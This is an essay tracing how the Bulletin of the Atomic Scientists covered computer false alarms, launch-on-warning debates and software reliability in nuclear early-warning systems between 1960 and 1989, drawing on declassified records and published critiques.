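# Computers, false alarms and accidental nuclear war in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1960 to 1989

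## Accidents, decisions and early warning in the 1960s

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is an American magazine about nuclear weapons and other dangers created partly by science. It was founded in 1945 by University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Its first editor, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, had written most of the Franck Report, according to the Nuclear Museum. In that report, a group of Chicago scientists warned the government in June 1945 against using the bomb. The founders wanted to tell the public what the weapons did. By the Bulletin's own account, they also feared that military secrecy would let leaders drift into nuclear confrontations without their citizens' consent. Many early authors had helped to build the bomb or run atomic policy. Leo Szilard and Henry Smyth wrote for the January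 1950 issue, and J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the July 1953 issue. The publisher describes the readers as science leaders, policy makers and the interested public, and a textbook firm advertised physics books to them in 1950.

During the Cold War, the Bulletin covered the risk of accidental nuclear war, one that no government planned, set off by a fault, a false alarm, a misreading or an unauthorised act. Worry about it grew when long-range missiles cut the time for checking a warning from hours to minutes.

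### From the radar to the president

In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the US Air Force called for a Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a line of radars it later built in Greenland, Alaska and England. The military historian Thomas Ray describes how it worked in *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*. At Thule in Greenland, four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, sent out two flat fans of radar energy at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. When an object crossed the fans, a computer used its position, course and speed to estimate its path and predict where it would land, to within 300 miles. Cable and radio links carried the result to Colorado Springs, the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack on North America. Displays there showed the areas of launch and impact, the minutes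 left until the next impact and an overall alarm level. The same data went to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles.

People then had to decide whether to believe the display. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, a 1987 article by the computer scientist Alan Borning in Communications of the ACM, describes the formal steps used in the 1980s. Duty officers first held a Missile Display Conference, which was fairly routine. If the warning still looked serious, they called a Threat Assessment Conference. Only the third stage, the Missile Attack Conference, involved the president.

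An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. Radars could detect it roughly halfway, which left about 15 minutes for all the remaining steps. In the later 1960s, radars gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines near the coast, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). David Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) estimates that a president facing a credible warning of an intercontinental attack would have perhaps 10 minutes to decide how to respond.

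Strategists disagreed about what to do with those minutes. Launch on warning means firing missiles in retaliation when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. It keeps the missiles from being destroyed before they can be launched, but the government may be answering an attack that never happened. Riding out the attack avoids that mistake, because the government retaliates only after it is certain that nuclear weapons have struck. In exchange, it accepts that it will lose some of its weapons, and perhaps its leaders, before it replies.

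American officials were debating whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack before the early-warning radars worked. According to declassified papers collected in *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), the scientist Jerome Wiesner briefed President Eisenhower in June 1959 on sensors that might allow the United States to fire its missiles before Soviet warheads reached them. In July 1960, the planning staff of the National Security Council thought it questionable to launch on the basis of a warning system alone, because ballistic missiles, unlike bombers, could not turn back. The planners wanted a reliable "bomb alarm", a set of detectors that would report nuclear explosions on American soil.

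### The moon over Thule

The Thule station began initial operation on 1 October 1960. Four days later the moon rose into its beams, and the alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest at the time. According to Ray's history, the echo appeared in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. The computer did not predict an impact, so NORAD's staff treated the warning as false.

Later accounts are more alarming. Borning and Wright write that the system reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, a figure that Ray does not give, and Wright notes that some accounts describe calm checking while others describe a "sense of panic". Ray was writing for the command that ran the radars, so he had some reason to make the episode sound orderly. But he wrote within four years of the event and used the contractor's final report and the command's half-yearly histories. The National Security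 Archive, which published extracts from a formerly top-secret 1975 study, also concludes that the staff soon understood the warning to be false. On this evidence, the United States did not come close to war that day.

In 1957 the Air Force had required the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but according to Borning, nobody had thought about the moon. The radar worked properly and detected a large object coming over the horizon where missiles would come. Engineers then stopped lunar echoes from reaching the computer. Other unexpected problems followed, and engineers fixed these too only after they had caused false alarms. Passing vehicles and test equipment near the antennas produced spurious reports. Satellites and their fragments set off alarms in both fans at Thule and at the Alaskan station until a modification in July 1961 removed them.

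Spending limits may also have contributed to the alarm. The original plan gave Thule three tracking radars, which could lock on to a single object and were intended partly to reduce false alarms. They were cut from the first phase of construction because of a spending ceiling, and work on a single tracker began only in October 1960, the month of the moonrise. The station therefore opened without a tracker, though it is uncertain whether one would have prevented the alarm.

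### Schelling's argument

In September 1960, a month before the moon alarm, the Bulletin published *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article on accidental war by Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. Schelling (1960) begins by complaining that novelists had thought harder about the subject than analysts had. He especially admired *Red Alert*, a paperback in which a SAC general finds a way to commit the United States to all-out war. Stories and newspapers described plenty of accidents, such as seagulls on a radar screen, a bomb falling from an aircraft or a deranged officer, but they seldom explained how any of these would lead to a war.

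Schelling's first premise is that decisions cause war, and that an accident can at most trigger such a decision. A government that wants to avoid accidental war therefore has to constrain decisions as well as prevent mishaps. It also follows that deterrence applies to accidental war, because a frightened leader who orders an attack after a false alarm is still comparing outcomes, only faster and with worse information. He is comparing a war that he starts now with a worse one that he thinks the other side may be about to start, whereas in calm times he would compare war with peace.

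His second premise is that a false alarm puts a government under terrible pressure only if there is a large advantage in striking first. If an hour's delay would do no harm, the government can wait and find out whether the war is real.

Schelling's comparison can be written as a simple formula, though he doesn't give one here. If a government expects losses of A from striking first and larger losses of B from being struck first, and p is the chance it gives to an imminent enemy attack, then its average losses from waiting are p × B. Striking first looks better once p exceeds A/B. If a first strike would cut expected losses from 100 to 40, that happens when the government puts the chance of attack above 40 per cent. If the enemy's weapons would survive the strike and hit back, A is close to B, and the government would have to be nearly certain of an attack before striking first looked better.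 Protecting weapons raises A/B, so a false alarm, which raises p, is less likely to push p past that threshold.

Under the third premise, each side knows that the other feels the same urgency, so each has to fear an attack launched out of fear. An American preparation meant as a precaution can then raise the Soviet estimate of p, and the Soviet response can raise the American estimate. Schelling sees a dilemma for deterrence here, because a bigger capacity to strike first is meant to make an enemy afraid to attack but may make him afraid to wait.

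He concludes from these premises that weapons able to survive an attack reduce the danger more than faster warning does. Both help a country to retaliate, and to that extent one can replace the other. But a country that depends on warning must either act on it, and risk starting a war by mistake, or wait, and risk losing its forces. New sensors do not remove that choice, because the country's leader may be "too indecisive, or too wise, to act with the alacrity of an electronic computer". A country with missiles in hardened silos, on submarines or on mobile launchers can take time to check whether a warning is real, and if its enemy knows this, the enemy can do the same.

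Benjamin Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019) traces the idea to a 1958 RAND paper in which Schelling treated deterrence as a system that could absorb shocks, much like the models of national income he had trained on. Wilson also argues that other strategists soon attached the word "stability" to basing and targeting policies they already favoured. This is a fair criticism of how people used the argument, but it doesn't undermine the reasoning about haste.

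### Accident-prone and accidental-war-prone

Schelling distinguishes between a system that is accident-prone, meaning that things often go wrong with it, and one that is accidental-war-prone, meaning that the people in charge are likely to respond to a mishap by starting a war. His example is airborne alert, the practice of keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. Critics said that it caused more accidents than keeping the bombers ready on the runway. Schelling accepts this for the sake of argument but says it does not settle the matter, because a president with part of the force safely aloft has less reason to act on an ambiguous alarm.

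In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The accident was grave, but it gave nobody a reason to think that the Soviet Union was attacking. It therefore fits the distinction, but the argument leaves out that a nuclear explosion in North Carolina would have been a catastrophe whether or not a war followed.

Schelling was less convincing about how Soviet leaders would see the bombers. He expected them to reason that a confident America would be calmer. But according to Wilson's history, in April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described a scenario in which American bombers take off because of a false radar signal, Soviet bombers do the same, and the two fleets meet over the Arctic, each taking the other as proof of an attack. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, raised much the same worry in private that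 month, which suggests that Gromyko's warning was more than propaganda. Both men had in mind bombers that take off on a warning, and a permanent airborne force makes this less necessary. But Soviet observers would still have had to tell a routine patrol from the start of a raid.

### The case for fewer weapons

Supporters of disarmament often cited accidental war as a reason to cut arsenals, arguing that fewer weapons would mean fewer accidents. Schelling replied that a small and vulnerable force could be more dangerous than a large and secure one, because both its owner and its enemy would be nervous. He added that, for a given number of weapons, a bigger budget can buy more safety through better communications, stricter command procedures and more protection against malfunction and mischief.

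A writer in the British socialist journal New Left Review made the opposing case in 1962, arguing that deterrence obliges each side to multiply, scatter and harden its weapons and keep them constantly ready. On this view, no safety mechanism can immobilise every weapon in such a force until the minute it is needed, and no control system can anticipate every form of aberrant behaviour, so the danger grows with the arsenal. Faster missiles also shorten the warning time. The writer conceded that nobody can calculate the probabilities, so the claim that the risk rises in "geometric progression" is an assertion.

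The two sides were closer than they look, since the New Left Review's writer places the danger more in human judgment than in defective weapons, which is nearly Schelling's first premise. They disagree about why people judge badly, and neither side had figures to settle the question. Schelling thinks people judge badly when they are rushed, and would give them forces that allow delay. His opponents think people will err at some rate however much time they have, and would reduce both the occasions for error and the damage each error could do.

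The spending argument is half right about Thule. Tighter budgets did delay a radar meant to reduce false alarms, but more money would not have prevented the false alarm caused by the moon, because nobody had foreseen that problem. Making forces survivable could also require a great many weapons. One witness, cited by Burr, recalled that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence from 1961, told an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if that took 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Schelling would have recognised the priority given to survivability, though a supporter of disarmament would have seen so many missiles as part of an arms race.

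The physicist and Bulletin author Szilard had reached part of Schelling's conclusion two years earlier. In an unpublished draft, *On the Possibility of a Pax Russo-Americana in a Stable Atomic Stalemate* (Szilard, 1958), he predicted that the American emphasis on an instant counterblow would disappear once both countries had missiles in invulnerable bases. He still thought war might come through a mistake in judgment or, more probably, through a quarrel between two smaller countries that drew in the great powers on opposite sides. He therefore wanted a political settlement, or at least limits that each side would announce in advance on its own use of the bomb. He also saw a problem with submarines, which Schelling counted among the secure forces. Radar can trace a missile fired from land back to its base, but if several nations had missile submarines, a government that lost a city might not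 know whom to blame.

Schelling wanted arms control to include cooperation between enemies as well as the removal of weapons. He wanted observers who could confirm in a crisis that neither side was preparing to attack, a quick way to tell the other side that an explosion had been an accident, and a plan for both sides to stand down from high alert together, since whichever side did so first would be vulnerable.

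A false alarm during the Berlin crisis tested some of this. On 24 November 1961 SAC's headquarters received signals suggesting that the United States might be under attack, and crews around the world rushed bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs to the runways. The alert lasted four minutes and no bomber took off, Richard Fryklund (1962) reported in *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in the Washington Star the following April. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, said afterwards that he had suspected a failure in the signals and had not alerted the president. The fault led to nothing worse than an alert because officers could reverse the first response and the commander felt able to doubt what he was told. This fits Schelling's account well, but the fault came in the middle of a crisis, when Power might easily have judged differently.

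### Doomsday machines and the missile crisis

Schelling's first premise assumes that somebody decides at the time. The strategist Herman Kahn had imagined a weapon that would need no such decision. In the version that Air & Space Forces Magazine printed, a buried device able to destroy all human life is connected to a computer, which is connected to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Kahn offered the machine as a caricature to clarify thinking about deterrence. According to a report in Time, the physicist W. H. Clark wrote in the Bulletin in the early 1960s that both superpowers could already build bombs close to Kahn's idea, and that they would be fairly cheap and simple. The only decision about setting off such a machine is made when somebody writes its program. A fault in the sensors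 could then set it off without any further decision, so Schelling's claim about accidents would not hold.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led the Bulletin to return to the danger of war in a series of editorials from December 1962 to February 1963. *Deja Vu and Nuclear Roulette* (Wargowski, 2022) revisits them. The National Security Archive notes that false warnings during the crisis, some involving NORAD, remained virtually unknown for many years, so the editorial writers lacked important evidence.

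Schelling's remedy also depended on silos that could withstand an attack. Over the next two decades both countries built missiles accurate enough to threaten hardened silos, though not submarines at sea. Launching on warning began to look attractive again as a way to save the land-based missiles. The argument over it was well under way when NORAD's computers produced the false alerts of 1979 and 1980.

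## The false alerts of 1979 and 1980 and the dispute over launch on warning

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at SAC's headquarters and in the Pentagon's command centre showed a massive Soviet attack on the United States, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without President Carter. The senior duty officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, one step short of involving the president. Satellites and radars detected no launches, and the officers called off the alert after about six minutes. Simulated data from software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow entered the live warning display.

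On 3 June 1980, at 1.26 a.m. Nebraska time, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and more 18 seconds later. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles approaching, and the Pentagon's screens began to show submarine-launched missiles. SAC's duty controller ordered about 100 B-52 crews to go to their bombers and start the engines. Missile crews went on higher alert, and a command aircraft took off from Hawaii.

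The duty officers at the three centres had good reasons to doubt the warning. NORAD's screens were clear, the numbers elsewhere followed no logical pattern, and the displays differed between command posts. According to Borning, who relied mainly on a Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, the officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. Declassified papers suggest a longer episode, with about half an hour between the first false reading and the end of SAC's own alert. NORAD left the equipment as it was in the hope that the error would recur, and it did on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's crews started their engines again, but a White House memorandum, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers contained this alert without a Threat Assessment Conference.

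Real objects and missiles caused other alarms in the same months. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Colonel William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, took the call, found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kurile Islands. This was not unusual, but one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). Officers held at least four Threat Assessment Conferences in eight months, including those of November and June.

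### How a failed chip produced an attack

The June fault was in a communications multiplexer, a computer that combined several streams of data and passed them on. It received the results of NORAD's analysis and helped send them to SAC, the Pentagon and Ottawa. NORAD's own screens were clear because the error arose after the data had left its analysts.

The computer continuously sent filler messages down the lines to confirm that they were working. Each filler message had the same form as a warning of attack, with a zero in the field for the number of missiles detected. When a chip failed, the computer began to put other digits in that field. Borning calls these digits random, while the National Security Archive describes zeros turning into twos, so that 000 became 002 and then 200. The receiving computers could not tell such a message from a real warning because the system used none of the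 standard methods for detecting errors.

A simple method would have caught these examples. The computer analysing the sensor data could add up the digits of the missile count and attach the last digit of the total as a check. The receiving computer would repeat the sum and reject the message if its last digit differs from the one attached.

| Count sent | Check digit sent | Count received | Check digit recalculated | Result |
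|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 000 | 0 | accepted |
| 000 | 0 | 002 | 2 | rejected |
| 000 | 0 | 200 | 2 | rejected |

A single check digit is weak protection, because if the same fault also turned that digit into a 2, the receiver would accept a count of 002. Engineers therefore use longer codes. A randomly corrupted message has about one chance in 65,000 of passing a 16-bit check. The check also has to be calculated before the data reach the faulty part, or the computer will attach a valid check to a wrong number. Another remedy would have been to give filler messages their own format, so that a damaged one could not look like an attack. The Pentagon blamed "faulty message design" as well as the chip.

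### What the declassified records changed

Officials publicly attributed each alert to a small, specific cause. They told reporters that someone had loaded the wrong tape in November 1979 and that a 46-cent chip had failed in June 1980. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) still repeats the tape explanation. Borning gives a similar account, in which a test tape was on a computer that someone had mistakenly connected to the live system.

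The internal papers show less certainty about the cause. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the November alert, and NORAD never managed to reproduce the failure exactly. Its officers had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was refused for lack of funds. Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. Three more false alerts followed within three months, the first a minor one on 28 May that the public did not learn about for decades.

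On 14 June Gerald Dinneen, an assistant secretary of defence, told his superiors that investigators thought the chip was the likely cause of the June alerts but were not completely sure. A few days later he presented the chip to the press. In July Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The chip is still the most likely cause, but the evidence was weaker than the public explanation implied.

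The best-known story about the alerts is also the hardest to assign to a particular date. Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, tells it in his memoirs. Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that no other warning system had picked up a launch.

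The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates Odom's call to Brzezinski to 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's statement that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour of the call fits the June alert, and so does the figure of 2,200, which consists of twos and zeros like the false counts that month. But after the June alert Odom wrote "I monitored the call last night – eerie". If the note was for Brzezinski, that is an odd thing to tell a man he had woken with the news. An online forum post, *On June 3, 1980, warning*, reports that Odom's notes have led to doubts about whether the call happened at all, and that Brzezinski may have merged two alarms. The story is too uncertain to show how close anyone came to asking the president for a decision.

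### Dumas on human error

In November 1980, five months after the June alerts, the Bulletin published *Human Fallibility and Weapons* by the political economist Lloyd Dumas. *Human Factor and the risk of Nuclear War*, by Vigre Lundius, quotes Dumas's conclusion that permanent safety from nuclear disaster would require perfection, but "in the world of human beings, perfection is unachievable". The more weapons a country deploys, and the more widely it spreads them, the more people will handle them and the greater the chance that someone will cause a disaster by mistake.

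Later authors drew on Dumas's evidence. Borning credits him with worrying statistics on drinking, drug use and aberrant behaviour among people with access to nuclear weapons. In *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986), Abrams, a radiologist at Stanford, cites a 1980 work by Dumas, probably this article, for the claim that human error causes more failures in major weapons and space vehicles than mechanical faults do. He also cites it on the boredom of repetitive duty and on underground missile posts, where idle crews may live in something like solitary confinement.

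According to Abrams, a 1980 Pentagon survey of more than 15,000 service personnel found that 27 per cent had used drugs in the previous 30 days, and 21 per cent reported that drugs had impaired their work. Seven per cent were dependent on alcohol. The survey covered the whole military, and most of those surveyed had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The Air Force, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had the lowest rate of recent drug use, at 14 per cent.

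The services screened people for nuclear duties through the Personnel Reliability Program. According to Vigre Lundius's booklet, the military permanently removed 66,000 people from these duties as unreliable between 1975 and 1990. This number is hard to interpret because each removal is evidence both of a problem and of a commander who noticed it. Abrams's paper describes a more troubling case, in which congressional investigators found 23 suspected drug users in an army missile battalion who kept their places in the programme because there was no hard evidence against them.

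A little arithmetic illustrates Dumas's point about numbers. If each of n weapons has a small, independent chance q of causing a disaster through human error in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly n × q. If q is one in a million, 10,000 weapons give a chance of about 1 per cent a year, and 20,000 give about 2 per cent.

This works well for accidents with the weapons themselves, such as bombs falling from aircraft, but less well for the false alerts, which began in one warning network. Halving the arsenal would not have kept the test data off NORAD's screens. Fewer crews would have received the resulting orders, but whether a false alert leads to war depends more on what those orders are and how long people have to question them.

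### The case for launching on warning

American war plans were moving towards a faster response when these alerts occurred. From 1 October 1979, two days before the Mount Hebo alarm, the nuclear war plan included an option to fire Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force, before the first Soviet warhead landed. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that officials called this "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the term to mean the same as launch on warning. SAC used it only for a launch after commanders had confirmation of an attack.

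The main argument for the option was deterrence. A Soviet general could not count on destroying the Minutemen if their silos might be empty when his warheads arrived. Brown had argued in 1970, before he became defence secretary, that the capability would make such an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. The option also cost less than building new missiles and somewhere safe to put them. The Congressional Research Service (1981) listed it among nine proposals for dealing with the Minutemen's vulnerability.

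Launch on warning could deter the Soviet Union as long as Soviet planners thought it possible. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning therefore stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners uncertain. But a threat to launch within minutes is credible only if sensors, crews and procedures are ready to carry it out, and that readiness also makes it possible for a president to launch by mistake. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Congress that American forces were in practice "operationally geared for launch on warning", whatever the stated policy.

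The physicist Richard Garwin made the most detailed public case for launch on warning in International Security in the winter of 1979–80. According to Borning, who quotes him at length, Garwin wanted a reliable system that the government would switch on only if American submarines became vulnerable. If several infrared satellites signaled a massive attack, the United States would launch about 50 unarmed Minuteman missiles, which a coded command could arm in flight. The response would be fixed in advance, so leaders would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way.

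Garwin argued that this would add no danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch. The missiles would need secret codes to arm and fire, and he calculated the chance that lightning or electrical noise would imitate one. He expected fewer than one signal a year that even resembled a code. Even if 1,000 arrived every minute, and a single 20-digit code were enough to fire the missiles, the chance of a random launch would be about five in a trillion a year, because there are 10²⁰ such codes and about 526 million signals would arrive in a year. Garwin estimated that this risk would shorten the average human life by less than 0.1 seconds, which is about right. If the launch killed everyone on Earth, the average loss over a 70-year life would be about 0.4 seconds, and it would be below 0.1 seconds if fewer than a quarter of people died.

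### The objections

Borning accepts the calculation "in a narrow sense" but calls it very misleading because so many other things could go wrong. If satellites report an attack that is not happening and the president believes the report, the missiles will receive a genuine code. A fuller estimate of the yearly risk would multiply the number of serious false warnings by the chance that people accept one, then add Garwin's figure. With four serious false warnings a year, close to the record of 1979–80, and an invented 1-in-10,000 chance that officers and leaders would accept each one, a mistaken launch would occur once in 2,500 years on average. That risk is more than 70 million times as large as the one Garwin calculated.

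Garwin did consider false warnings. He said that a launch might happen "in response to false indication of sensors", so he wanted only 50 missiles to be launched, all unarmed. A mistaken launch would then waste 50 missiles instead of starting a war, as long as nobody sent the arming command.

But Borning objects that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and could not know that they were unarmed. The plan would also drop the existing rule that two different kinds of sensor must agree, since Garwin would act on satellite data without waiting for radar. In the alerts of 1979 and 1980, officers were able to dismiss the computers' reports because they checked them against the sensors. The critics therefore have the stronger argument on false warnings.

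Other critics had practical objections. Odom, writing inside the White House in the autumn of 1979, wanted the new option cancelled. He thought the warning system was too poor to show whether American missiles were under attack. He also noted that many of the launched missiles would be aimed at Soviet silos that were already empty. Their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. Pentagon analysts had written in 1978 that a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, but that policy should not require such a quick decision.

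A 1981 Pentagon report considered an attack that opened with submarine missiles aimed at the command system. In that scenario, the first strikes on command posts and communications came three and a half minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send out the order in that time. Launch on warning was therefore least dependable against this kind of attack, which left the least time to check the warning.

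The council of the Federation of American Scientists, a group of about 7,000 members that lobbied on science and security, had opposed launch on warning in April 1979. In *National Security Planning Gone Looney* (1979), the federation asked both superpowers to keep forces that could ride out any attack and not to buy weapons that would push the other into launching on warning. The newsletter lists Garwin as a sponsor of the federation, so the dispute was partly among allies.

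The same newsletter printed a passage in which Brown wrote that the United States could retaliate with thousands of warheads even without the Minutemen. If so, the country could wait to make sure that an attack was real, even if it lost the silos in the meantime. In *Launch under Attack*, published in Scientific American, Steinbruner (1984) treated the pressure to adopt the policy as a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance. That was close to Schelling's 1960 view that a country with secure forces does not need to hurry.

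### A false alert during a crisis

Officials could reply that people had dismissed every false alert. Brown told Carter to expect more of them, but said there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Brzezinski told Carter in a memorandum that, after the June alerts, the command centres kept a secure telephone line permanently open so that they could overrule a false signal sooner. Borning agreed that the United States had been "nowhere near to launching its missiles". People had time to notice that a computer was wrong, and two independent sensor systems were very unlikely to give false warnings at the same time.

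His reassurance applied to quiet times. The officers doubted their screens partly because a Soviet attack that night made no sense, but in a crisis it might. Suppose a display is 1,000 times as likely to appear during an attack as on an ordinary night. An officer who had put the chance of attack at one in a million should raise his estimate to about one in 1,000, and would look for a fault. If he had put it at one in 100 because the two countries were already fighting, the same display should raise his estimate to about 91 per cent.

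Several misleading reports can also arrive together. Borning recounts that one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders heard reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Each report made the others more believable, and a senior American general reportedly feared that together they might trigger NATO's plan for a nuclear attack.

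Borning also feared, much as Gromyko had in 1958, that a false alert on one side would set off a real one on the other. The Pentagon saw no rise in Soviet readiness in June 1980, but when reporters asked whether such a chain reaction could happen, an assistant secretary of defence answered, "I'm going to duck that question." The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter about the November 1979 alert, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

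The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, later argued that officials had learned too little because they blamed a chip or a careless operator instead of the way they had designed the system. The Bulletin returned to the human side of the problem in October 1985 with Lincoln Bloomfield's *Nuclear Crisis and Human Frailty*. By then officers had a good record of dismissing false alerts, but almost entirely in peacetime. As far as the public knew, the American and Soviet command systems had never been on high alert at the same time, and the conference that would have brought in the president had never met.

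## Software that cannot be tested in use: Strategic Computing and missile defence

Engineers could replace the chip that failed in June 1980 and add an error check to its messages. It was much harder to find out how the programs in a warning system would behave during a nuclear crisis, because such crises were rare and too dangerous to create for a test. This problem mattered more after 1983, when the Reagan administration announced two programmes that would leave more decisions to computers. The Strategic Computing Initiative was a plan by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop military uses of AI and faster computers. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was meant to produce a defence against ballistic missiles, partly based in space.

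### Failed parts, coding errors and wrong specifications

Engineers can cope with parts that break by measuring how often they fail, buying better ones, or installing several copies and using the majority result. If each of three computers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail that day is about three in a million.

Extra copies of a program give no such protection, because each copy contains the same mistakes. Some are coding errors, where the program does something other than what its designers specified. Borning describes a program that engineers used to predict how well nuclear reactors would survive earthquakes. It should have ignored the signs of the numbers it added, but it kept them, so 5 and −5 came to 0 instead of 10. Five reactors shut down in 1979 after somebody noticed the mistake. Borning was unsure how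 to classify it, since there was probably no written specification to compare the program with.

A program can also follow its specification and still be wrong if its designers left something out. This happened when the moon rose over Thule in 1960. A mathematical proof that the radar's program was correct would not have helped, since such a proof shows only that a program matches its specification. Borning suggests calling it a proof of "relative consistency" rather than of correctness.

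Ordinary testing has the same weakness. Designers test a system in the circumstances they expect, so they will probably also forget to test whatever they forgot to specify. Such omissions are likely to appear only when the system is used under real conditions. The one at Thule appeared quickly because the moon rises regularly. But a warning system also has to work when both superpowers are on high alert, and Borning points out that testing it properly would require many periods of great tension, which would be far too dangerous.

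The same difficulty affected the equipment. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere creates an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. After a test in the Pacific in 1962, streetlights failed and burglar alarms rang in Hawaii, 800 miles away. The United States stopped testing in the atmosphere the following year, so engineers had to study the pulse with simulators and underground explosions, while electronics became more sensitive to it. The Bulletin covered the subject in March 1983 in *Electromagnetic Pulse: The Uncertain Certainty*.

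Repairing the errors that testers find can introduce new ones. Borning quotes a software textbook's estimate that this happens in 20 to 50 per cent of repairs. Suppose a program contains 100 errors. At 20 per cent, the first 100 repairs would create about 20 new errors, repairing those would create about four more, and so on, for a total of about 125 repairs on average. At 50 per cent, the total would be about 200.

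This assumes that the engineers can find every new error. If the new ones appear only in battle, work will stop after the first 100 repairs with 20 to 50 errors still in the program. An error of this sort delayed the first space shuttle launch. A repair to an earlier timing fault had left a 1-in-67 chance that the shuttle's computers would be out of step when the crew switched them on.

### The Bulletin's assessment of Strategic Computing

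DARPA set out its plan in *Strategic Computing* (1983). It wanted $600 million over five years for faster hardware and for AI, especially expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules written by human specialists. The plan began with three military projects: a robot vehicle for the army that could find its own way, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and a battle management system for the navy that would forecast events and suggest what to do.

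In December 1984 the Bulletin published *Strategic Computing: An Assessment*, a critique by Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman. All three belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which had grown out of a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. According to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility and had about 3,100 members at its peak in the late 1980s. Its members disagreed about whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Smith, the first president, preferred to argue from the limits of computers, a subject on which members could speak as experts.

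The Bulletin article follows his preference. In the passage that Finn and DuPont quote, it says that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". It therefore opposes using them to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

A related text appeared in Communications of the ACM in February 1985, and the magazine Computers and People reprinted it that spring. It has nearly the same title and makes the same argument, but it lacks the sentences that Finn and DuPont quote from the Bulletin, so it is a different version.

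The 1985 version examines DARPA's argument that it needed much more capable computers. DARPA said that battles were becoming too fast for people to manage without computers, but that existing computers were too inflexible for unpredictable situations, so commanders had to rely on people, who could not cope either. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman accept that war is fast and unpredictable, but reply that there may be no reliable way to make decisions in such conditions, "with computers or with humans". They see the remedy as political, because better computers would encourage governments to rely on decisions that nobody can make well.

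Their main technical point is that expert systems lack common sense. Somebody who gives a friend directions to a house does not mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend will know what to do about them. Nobody can list in advance all the knowledge that such a journey might require, and an expert system has only the rules that somebody thought to write. In their view, human common sense, and the time to use it, have stopped the false alerts so far.

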